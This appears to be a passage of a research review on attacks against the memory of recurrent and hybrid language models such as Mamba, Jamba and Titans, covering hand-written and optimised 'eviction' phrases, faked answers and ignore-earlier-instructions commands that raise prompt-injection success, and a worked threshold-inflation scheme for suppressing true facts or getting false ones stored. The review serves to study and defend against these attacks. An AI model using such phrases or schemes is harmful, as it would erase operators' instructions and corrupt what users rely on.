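The attack relies on contraction. Suppose every token in a phrase shrinks the state to at most a fraction ρ of its previous size. After L tokens, no more than ρᴸ of the old state is left. The attacker ends the phrase with the token that writes most strongly, and m is the size of that last write. The last write outweighs the remains of the old state once

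L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/ρ)

If the old state is ten times as large as the last write, this takes 4 tokens at ρ = 0.5, 22 at ρ = 0.9 and 230 at ρ = 0.99.

A short phrase could erase the state in this way, but the argument doesn't prove that any phrase achieves a small ρ. Ordinary text also shrinks the state, so whether a phrase can do so much faster depends on how strongly real tokens can raise Δ. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee erasure. An old state that is smaller than the newest write may still be readable, because the layers above can amplify small differences.

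### A reading test with a hostile phrase in the middle

To measure forgetting, the researchers built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Each abstract has one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and a second model checked them. The abstracts are recent enough that they shouldn't have been in the tested models' training data.

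In the main test, the model reads a target abstract, the hostile phrase, six unrelated abstracts, and then questions about the target. The phrase comes after the target because an eviction attack requires that order. The abstracts average 261 tokens, so the model must also retain the target through more than 1,500 tokens of harmless text. Some prompts open with a warning to disregard any instruction to forget, and some include a reminder of the target's title just before the questions.

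The researchers wrote seven phrases by hand, without access to the model's weights. The phrases use tricks familiar from *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. Some are instructions to ignore what came before. Others imitate the model's answer to make the earlier task appear finished.

The benchmark's skill score subtracts the effect of guessing:

(accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

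The score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect answers, and the researchers count anything below chance as 0. Mamba-2.8B, with 2.8 billion parameters, lost 62% of this score on average when the prompt contained a hostile phrase. This corresponds to a fall in accuracy to roughly 55%, from an average of 61.5% without a phrase across all combinations of warning and reminder. Mamba retained little of the abstract even without a hostile phrase, so a modest loss of accuracy removed most of its score.

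Five of the seven phrases, all containing a faked answer, lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points. The other two, a plain command to ignore earlier instructions and a false system warning, lowered it by less than two points each. With 960 answers per phrase, a difference between two conditions has a standard error of about two points. The five larger drops are therefore probably real, but they are too similar in size to rank the phrases reliably.

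Pythia-2.8B is a Transformer with the same size, training data and context length as Mamba-2.8B, but it uses attention. It is a weak control because it could barely do the task. Its skill score rose by 58% on average when the prompt contained a hostile phrase, but on prompts without the warning or the reminder, this was a rise from about 52% of answers correct to 53%. Both results are close to guessing. Pythia retained almost nothing of the abstract, so its scores can't show whether a phrase would have made it forget. Three other Transformers, SmolLM3-3B and two Llama models, were unaffected by the phrases. They are better controls because they can do the task, although they also had instruction training, which Mamba-2.8B lacked.

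### Was the information really gone?

The researchers describe the damage as irreversible overwriting, but some of their results suggest that the state still held some of the facts and the model had trouble using them. For the five harmful phrases, accuracy averaged 52.5% on plain prompts and 56.7% with the reminder. The reminder gives only the title of the target abstract, so it can't restore lost facts. If the improvement is real, it must come from facts the state still held. However, the reminder also raised accuracy by 1.7 points without a harmful phrase, and the remaining 2.5-point difference is small enough to be noise.

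The warning at the start of the prompt lowered Mamba's accuracy from 62.1% to 59.6% even when the prompt contained no hostile phrase. The researchers suggest that the warning acted as extra noise, since longer prompts tend to reduce accuracy. A recurrent model must also keep the warning in the same state as the abstract for the warning to help later.

A second experiment tested how much the wording mattered. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new phrases, get their scores and try again. The most harmful phrase it found for Mamba was a faked answer claiming that the preceding text had been deleted, which lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A matching phrase claiming that the text had been kept still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so most of the damage came from the faked answer itself rather than from what it claimed.

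This fits the contraction argument, in which a token's effect on Δ matters rather than its meaning. It also fits a simpler account, in which the model treats whatever follows the faked answer as a new exchange. The model might then fail to use the abstract even if its state still contains it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could save the hidden state just before the phrase, restore it afterwards and see whether accuracy recovers.

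The search also gives an idea of how much these measurements vary. Its baseline, with the reminder and no hostile phrase, was 59.2%, while the main benchmark gave 63.8% with the same instructions. This 4.6-point gap is nearly as large as the smallest significant drop, though details of the two runs may have differed.

### Why saturating the first layer was not enough

The most direct evidence of overwriting comes from Mamba's first layer. The researchers compared the layer's state after an abstract followed by a phrase with its state after the phrase alone. A cosine close to 1 between the two states means the abstract has left almost no trace. The researchers built six-token phrases one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. The highest cosine in 100 runs was 0.997, for a gibberish phrase. The search requires access to the hidden state, so an attacker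 would need a copy of the model.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best phrases found so far, pushed the cosine above 0.998 in every run, but most of these phrases hurt accuracy less than the handwritten ones. The researchers conclude that saturating the first layer is necessary but not sufficient for a phrase to do harm. Their experiments are better evidence that it is insufficient than that it is necessary, since a phrase might also do harm through later layers alone.

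The optimised phrases may have had so little effect for two reasons. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, each with its own state, so clearing the first layer's state leaves 63 others that may still hold the abstract. Even in the first layer, a cosine of 0.997 allows a difference of about 8% of the state's length, which might be enough to carry information.

One optimised phrase seemed far more powerful, but its results are doubtful until someone rescores them. The paper reports that the phrase, which contained a special end-of-text marker, reduced the skill scores of Mamba, Pythia and a large hybrid model called Jamba to zero. However, the paper's appendix attributes a zero score for Mamba with the same marker alone to a scoring error.

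The scoring error also affected one of the seven handwritten phrases, the false system warning, which at first appeared to reduce Mamba's score to zero. The scoring program removed the prompt from the output by counting characters, and for this phrase the count was off by one. It cut the first letter from every "True" and "False" and marked the answers wrong. With correct scoring, Mamba's accuracy was 0.597 with the phrase, close to the 0.615 without it. The automated search for Mamba phrases had favored phrases that triggered the same error, so the researchers excluded 38 of its 146 phrases.

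The correction changes the paper's explanation of how the attack works. The researchers had measured the length of each layer's output vector just after the phrase. In layers 28 to 37, longer vectors went with lower skill scores, with a correlation of −0.97 in layer 29. The researchers propose that the phrase first saturates the first layer and then causes unusually large outputs in the middle layers, where earlier studies of Mamba had located factual associations.

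That correlation still includes the false zero caused by the scoring error. The phrase that received it produced the longest vector in layer 29, 12.06 compared with 9.49 for no phrase, but did almost no harm. With the phrase's corrected score on prompts that include the reminder, the correlation falls to about −0.1. Leaving the phrase out gives −0.94, but from only seven points. So large outputs in the middle layers may accompany some harmful phrases, but they can also accompany a nearly harmless one. Perry's image experiments similarly suggest that an input's strangeness is not a reliable measure of harm.

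The same team later trained a detector on the outputs of Mamba's layers. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) reports that the detector identified résumés containing hostile phrases with a document-level F1 of 99.3%, or 91.6% when the phrases had structures absent from its training data.

### Mamba-2 and Nemotron-3-Nano

Mamba-2 multiplies each head's whole state by a single decay factor, so a token that sets the factor near zero clears that head's state. An attacker has to find text that does this in many heads at once.

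The seven handwritten phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2-2.7B. It answered about 56% of questions correctly without a phrase, and between 53% and 63% with one. Three phrases raised its accuracy. Each percentage is based on only 240 answers, so even the largest difference could be due to chance.

The automated search was more successful. Of the 95 phrases it tried on Mamba-2, 37 reduced accuracy to chance or slightly below, and all 37 imitated an answer. The search selected phrases by their score on the same benchmark, which exaggerates how harmful the best ones are. Still, noise alone probably wouldn't produce so many failures with the same structure. The researchers' conclusion that Mamba-2 is vulnerable seems fair, but the model's accuracy was only about six points above chance before the attack.

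Nemotron-3-Nano combines 23 Mamba-2 layers with 6 attention layers and uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It answered about 95% of questions correctly without a hostile phrase, and six of the seven phrases left its accuracy at that level or higher. The seventh, the false system warning, lowered it to 84%. The same phrase had caused the scoring error in other models. That error can't fully explain the drop, because it would have marked every answer wrong, but the result needs an independent check. The researchers didn't run their automated search on Nemotron, so phrases designed for it might do more damage.

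### Jamba and prompt injection

Jamba-1.7-Mini is a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. None of the handwritten phrases affected its retrieval, and its skill score stayed at 0.992 or above in every condition. The attention layers can look up the abstract directly, so damage to the hidden state does not necessarily affect the answer.

The researchers then tested whether the same kinds of phrase make prompt injection more effective. In this benchmark, the model should do one task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, but the text contains an instruction to do another. The attack success value is higher when the model does the injected task. The first row of the table is for the injected instruction alone, and the other rows put a phrase before it.

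| Phrase before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Formatting break | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Command to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Faked answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

For Jamba, the combined phrase raised the attack's success from 0.490 to 0.743, a factor of about 1.5. It raised success by a factor of 1.27 for the smaller Llama and lowered it for the larger one. The researchers take this as evidence of a weakness that is specific to models with a recurrent state and persists even in a large hybrid.

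The separate phrases don't support this reading nearly as well. A faked answer multiplied success by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no recurrent state. The command to ignore earlier text had about the same relative effect on Jamba and the smaller Llama, and the formatting break had a greater relative effect on the larger Llama than on Jamba. In absolute terms, though, the faked answer raised success more for Jamba, by 0.223 compared with 0.126 for the larger Llama.

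Jamba's results differ clearly from the other models' only with the combined phrase. On the larger Llama, the command to ignore earlier text cut the attack's success almost in half, perhaps because Llama was trained to recognise such commands as attacks. The three models differ in size, training data and instruction training as well as in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hidden state.

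Another reason for doubt is that Jamba had perfect retrieval on questions about text that came before the phrases, so the model as a whole had not forgotten that text. The phrases may have made the injected instruction look more legitimate without erasing anything. Or attention may have preserved the facts while the damaged state no longer held the user's task. Restoring the hidden state after the phrase, as suggested for Mamba, would help decide between these explanations.

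### A later attack by another researcher

A short search found no independent replication of these experiments and only one follow-up attack by another author. In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) used gradients, which require access to the weights, to find prompts that shrink the hidden state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model as quickly as possible. Bonetto reports that the slowest-fading state entry kept 32% of its value after one token, down from 98%, and that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%.

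If this result holds up, it would be much stronger evidence for contraction than the handwritten phrases, because the attack targets the shrinking factor directly. But parts of the paper are hard to believe. Bonetto reports losses of 42 to 53 points across tasks that include mathematical word problems and writing computer programs. Language models of this size normally solve almost no such problems, so their scores should have been too low to fall by 42 points.

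Another experiment limited the surviving fraction to 0.99 in one of the model's 24 layers, and accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. Yet elsewhere in the paper, accuracy is above 80% whenever this fraction is at least 0.95. Bonetto explains that forcing a limit on a layer differs from observing a naturally high value, but the effect is still surprisingly large. The attack needs repeating on a larger model that can do the tasks.

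### What carries over to delta-rule memories and Titans

The same search found no attack test on a DeltaNet-type model. Such a test would be worthwhile because these models also depend on a compressed summary of past input. *ReplaySSM*, a post about making recurrent models faster at inference, groups Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention with Mamba-2 because they share this dependence.

The contraction argument applies almost unchanged to Gated DeltaNet. If every token in a phrase has a forget gate of at least α, then 1 − α replaces ρ, because the delta rule's erasing (with unit keys and β between 0 and 1) never makes the old content larger. As with Mamba, this does not establish whether any text can hold the gate far enough open.

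Plain DeltaNet has no forget gate, so a short phrase can't clear its memory in this way. Since each write erases only along its own key, six tokens leave at least 58 directions of a 64-dimensional memory untouched.

The earlier forget-gate calculation applies to Titans, but momentum can restore some of the erased content. Titans has separate gates for erasing and writing, so unlike in Mamba, the tokens that erase the most are not necessarily the ones that write the most.

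The Mamba results provide much less evidence about forced writes. Mamba does not compare a new value with the one it already stores, so a contradiction has no special effect on the size of the write. A faked answer might produce a large residual in a Titans memory or hardly any, and the Mamba experiments can't show which. The exact phrases are also unlikely to transfer, since the same seven had different effects on Mamba and Mamba-2.

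Learning during use can cause harms other than lost facts. Antonelli and colleagues found that test-time training can weaken the safety training of language models.

The hybrid results are the most relevant to the delta-rule models already released. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use full attention in one layer out of four, a larger share than in Jamba or Nemotron. If attention protected retrieval in Jamba and Nemotron, it should help at least as much in the Qwen models, as long as the target text is still in the context window. A Titans-style model would lack this protection for text that has left its attention window.

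## What surprise gates store when nobody is attacking

Mamba has no surprise gate, so the attacks on it can't show what such a gate lets through. Several recent systems have one, and their designers have measured what it selects from ordinary input. Most of these systems use a hard gate, which writes only when surprise passes some threshold. Titans, by Behrouz and colleagues, instead uses a soft gate, which makes each write larger or smaller.

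A hard gate helps against an attacker by blocking small writes completely, so they can't add up. It can also protect what the memory already holds. *AURA* (Chen, 2026) describes a robot memory in which a closed gate skips the forgetting step as well as the write, so an attacker who wants to erase something first has to get the gate open. But a hard gate can also miss a legitimate fact entirely, where a soft gate would have stored at least a trace of it.

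### Why a hard gate may miss the start of the text

Whether a hard gate stores a fact may depend on where the fact appears in the text, especially if the threshold moves. *SR-TTT* (Swamynathan, 2026) adds a second store to a small TTT model because the TTT memory compresses all its input and tends to lose exact strings such as names and codes. A gate copies the keys and values of surprising tokens into a fixed-size cache, which the model searches with attention. A token passes the gate if its inner loss exceeds a moving threshold, the smoothed 95th percentile of recent losses, and the average loss of the surrounding chunk exceeds 80% of that threshold.

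A gate with a percentile threshold would probably miss many facts near the start. It only lets through tokens that stand out from their neighbours, and at the start ordinary words also have high inner losses because the memory hasn't adapted yet. Suppose ordinary tokens have losses between 3 and 6 at the start and between 1 and 2 later on. A code with a loss of 5 would stand out later but not at the start.

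Measurements from TTT layers without such a gate fit this expectation. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) plots the inner loss of TTT layers in a 125-million-parameter model, averaged over test sequences of 2,048 tokens. As the model read further into a sequence, its updated weights reduced the loss by a larger margin relative to the starting weights.

The chunk condition could make the gate miss facts later in the text too. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a 64-token chunk contains an eight-token code. Each token of the code has a loss of 5, and each of the other 56 has a loss of 1. The low-loss tokens bring the chunk average down to 1.5, and it must exceed 1.6, so the gate would reject the code even though each of its tokens is far above the threshold.

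No one has tested whether Titans has a similar bias against early text, but it may behave differently. Its soft gate doesn't require the loss to exceed a percentile, so high losses at the start should produce large writes for an early fact and for everything around it. The fact would then enter the memory, but it would compete with much of the surrounding text, and forgetting would have more time to weaken it. Training could also teach the write gate to compensate.

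If the memory needs a few hundred tokens to settle, a hard gate would be unreliable for much of a short text but for only a tiny part of a million-token session. Those first tokens could still be important, since operators usually put their instructions first. An attacker might also be able to restart the settling period by clearing the memory through its forget gate or by changing the subject so abruptly that everything becomes surprising again.

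### How well high loss picks out useful updates

A gate can miss a fact, but it can also store text that isn't worth learning. *When to Ponder* (Sim, 2025) tested this by attaching a TTT layer to GPT-2 models of four sizes and feeding them code in 512-token chunks. The layer updates only on chunks whose inner loss exceeds a threshold, which adjusts so that about half of all chunks pass.

Sim compared the gate with an oracle that knows how much each update would help and picks the best half. The gate made the same choice as the oracle about 58% of the time, compared with 52% for random skipping. These are the prediction losses on Python code (lower is better):

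| GPT-2 size | No updates | Random half | Loss gate | Oracle's half | Every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 2.324 | 2.017 | 1.977 | 1.935 | 1.716 |
| 355M | 1.909 | 1.714 | 1.697 | 1.653 | 1.525 |
| 774M | 2.005 | 1.698 | 1.656 | 1.580 | 1.403 |
| 1.5B | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.576 | 1.518 | 1.384 |

Sim emphasises that the gate achieves 82–89% of the oracle's improvement over no updates. Random skipping achieves 70–79%, so most of the gate's benefit comes from updating at all rather than from its choice of chunks. Updating on every chunk works better than any selection of chunks, which suggests that nearly any write helps on ordinary code.

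The moving threshold may be part of the problem. In a side experiment on the smallest model, Sim used a fixed threshold on a related signal, how much one update reduces the inner loss, and the decisions matched the oracle's 80% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive because the signal and the sample also differed. Computing this signal requires making the update first.

Sim also ran the smallest model on code with its tokens shuffled. The prediction loss rose to 6.382 without updates, and the gated updates lowered it only to 6.329. So text can be very hard to predict and still give the memory almost nothing to learn. An attacker could use such text to take up writes if its inner loss is also high, but Sim did not report the inner loss.

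None of this directly measures what is worth remembering. Sim scores each update by how much it improves predictions within the same chunk, but a memory is supposed to help with later text. The oracle also treats chunks independently, even though each update changes the weights used for the next chunk. Every result comes from a single run.

A learned gate can do much better on a task it was trained on. Chen's gate is a small network that takes the current input, the last read from the memory and the inner loss, and decides whether to write. In a synthetic test, the model had to remember pairs of symbols from a stream full of distractors. With the largest memory, the gate wrote on about 11% of steps and every answer was correct. Models that wrote on about 15% of steps, at random or at regular intervals, got 37% right, and a model without memory got 25%.

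These numbers come from three seeds, and the gate was less reliable with smaller memories. Chen also trained a gate on a token-prediction loss, but it never opened in the main test, and Chen calls it a broken comparison. So the experiment doesn't show which training signal makes a gate selective. The distractors came from the same generator in training and testing, but an attacker would write distractors that look like the pairs the gate has learned to store.

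### New facts and false ones

Even a gate that reliably detects unfamiliar content can't separate true content from false. In *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026), a language model fine-tunes itself on surprising passages. Surprise here means a passage's average next-token surprisal, not the inner loss of a memory. Choi tested Qwen3-14B on 20 passages with familiar content, 20 about recent discoveries and 20 containing plausible falsehoods, such as a swapped mechanism or an exaggerated number.

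A fixed surprisal threshold of 1.65 perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar passages. The familiar ones averaged 1.25 and the 40 unfamiliar ones about 2.2. But the average surprisal of true and false passages differed by only 0.12 standard deviations.

Choi concludes that surprise alone can't separate new content from corrupt content. Choi designed the test to produce this result by writing the false passages so that their surprisal wouldn't identify them as false. But an attacker would do the same, and writing them evidently didn't require access to anything secret.

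Autolearn therefore adds a second check, in which the model asks itself questions about a passage and compares the answers with what it already knows. This hardly helped. Of the true passages, 14 out of 20 passed every question, and of the false ones, 13 out of 19 did. (Choi left one false passage out because it overlapped with a familiar one.)

Training on the false passages did little harm. The model answered 42.1% of direct questions about the false claims correctly before training, and between 36.8% and 47.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the raw text of all 40 passages, depending on the learning rate. These percentages are consistent with a set of 19 questions, which would mean the score changed by at most one question. A write can therefore pass a surprise gate without noticeably changing the model's answers, at least after this little training.

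*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) reports favourable results for a system that stores an image only if a small predictor fails to predict the features that a frozen vision network extracts from it. Objects from new classes got higher surprise scores than objects from known classes in 93–100% of random pairings. Storing only surprising images halved the storage without reducing accuracy on the oldest classes (84.2%, against 83.7% with full storage). Mouchon did not test mislabelled or hostile images. The system also stores separate examples instead of changing shared weights, so a bad entry wouldn't damage the ones next to it.

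### Raising the threshold

If the threshold follows recent losses, an attacker could suppress facts without altering them. A run of hostile text with high inner losses raises the threshold, and true facts that come afterwards may no longer pass. No one has tried this attack. The analysis below is derived from the published rules.

This example uses a gate like Swamynathan's. The paper doesn't give the smoothing rate, so the example assumes that after each block of 100 tokens, the new threshold is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the block's 95th-percentile loss. It also assumes that this percentile is 2 in ordinary text and 6 in hostile text, and that a true fact has a loss of 3. It ignores the chunk condition.

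| Text read so far | Threshold | Would the gate store the fact next? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 2.00 | Yes |
| 1 hostile block | 2.40 | Yes |
| 3 hostile blocks | 3.08 | No |
| 10 hostile blocks | 4.61 | No |
| 10 hostile blocks, then 5 ordinary ones | 3.54 | No |
| 10 hostile blocks, then 10 ordinary ones | 2.91 | Yes |

So ten hostile blocks make the gate miss the fact anywhere in the next ten ordinary blocks. Only a few tokens in each hostile block need to be surprising, because the 95th percentile depends only on the top 5% of the losses. In a block of 100 tokens, six with a loss of 6 are enough. If the other 94 have a loss of 1, the block's average is 1.3, which is too low for the chunk condition, so none of the hostile tokens would enter the cache and someone who inspected it afterwards would find nothing suspicious.

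The attack has to keep its losses high while the memory is learning, so repetition wouldn't work for long and the attacker would need varied or contradictory text. Ordinary documents might have the same effect by accident, such as when a page of serial numbers comes just before an important sentence. High losses at the start of a sequence could also have this effect.

Sim's threshold responds more slowly, to how often the gate has opened recently. According to the published formula, twenty chunks in a row that pass the gate raise the threshold by about 74%. It then keeps rising for another six chunks, to about double its original value, because the running average of openings is still above the 50% target. If none of the ordinary chunks that follow has a loss above 1.5 times the original threshold, the gate skips the first twenty, about 10,000 tokens. In Sim's experiments each sequence had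 only two chunks, so the threshold must have carried over between sequences. If a service shared one threshold among its users, one user's text could close the gate for another's.

Chen's gate has a similar weak point if its statistics keep updating during use. The gate rescales the inner loss using a running mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a fact with a loss of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean. If hostile text raises both to 2, the same fact is only half a standard deviation above the mean. The gate also takes the input itself, so it might still open.

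A fixed threshold avoids the problem, but it would let nearly everything through at the start of a sequence, and Choi notes that it needs recalibrating as the model learns. A designer could instead let the threshold move only within a set range. Titans has no threshold to raise, so this attack has no direct equivalent there.

### Where hostile text would count most

An attacker can best keep a true fact out of a percentile-gated store by putting high-loss text immediately before the fact. To get a false claim stored, it works better to avoid the start of the sequence and put predictable text before the claim, which lowers the threshold. In the example above, ten blocks with a 95th percentile of 0.5 would lower the threshold from 2 to about 1, so even a mildly surprising claim would pass. The author of a web page can include the predictable text on the page itself, without knowing what the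 model read before.

Only later text can push stored facts out of the cache. Swamynathan warns that under heavy load, the cache discards its oldest entries first, so a long run of surprising text would remove earlier facts however important they are.

Guaranteeing that the memory trains on every part of a text can reduce its dependence on position. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that train small added weights on a long document. The method divides the document into chunks of 1,024 tokens and gives each chunk at least one training step. The remaining steps go mostly to chunks where the model's predictions change when it sees the whole preceding text instead of only the last 512 tokens. Without the guaranteed minimum, the score on questions that combine facts from several places fell from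 27.0 to 15.0.

The guaranteed minimum matters most at the beginning. For the first 512 tokens, the recent text is the whole preceding text, so this measure gives them a value of exactly zero. The guarantee fails if there are more chunks than steps. A document of 32,000 tokens has about 32 chunks, so with a budget of eight steps, only the eight highest-scoring chunks get any. An attacker who could fill eight chunks with high-scoring text would take the whole budget. Text that contradicts something much earlier could score highly, because Mei and colleagues count changes in either direction.

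There is little evidence on position in a Titans memory. *On Memory* (2025) compares memory designs for world models, which predict the next frame of a simulated environment, and Titans did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. One explanation it offers is that Titans keeps surprising information, while predicting the next frame mostly requires recent information. If so, a surprising hostile passage might outlast more recent harmless text. But the paper also suggests a flaw in how such memories train, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

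A fairly small experiment could test how a fact's position affects storage and recall. Researchers would insert the same fact at five or more depths in otherwise ordinary text and record its inner loss, the write gate, the size of the write and whether the model recalls the fact at the end. Waide and Lieck's gate plots show that such recording is practical in a Titans memory. Storage and recall need separate measurements because a model can store a fact without ever learning to retrieve it. Researchers could also add several hundred tokens of harmless text at the front. If the model misses early facts because its memory is unsettled, it should retain a fact near the start much better with this added text.

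The same set-up could test an attack. Researchers would place a block of high-loss text at various distances before or after the fact, with ordinary text of the same length as a control. If the model has a moving threshold, they could repeat the test with the threshold frozen. If the high-loss block suppresses the fact only when the threshold can move, threshold inflation is the cause. If it suppresses the fact in both cases, the block is probably damaging the memory through its own writes.
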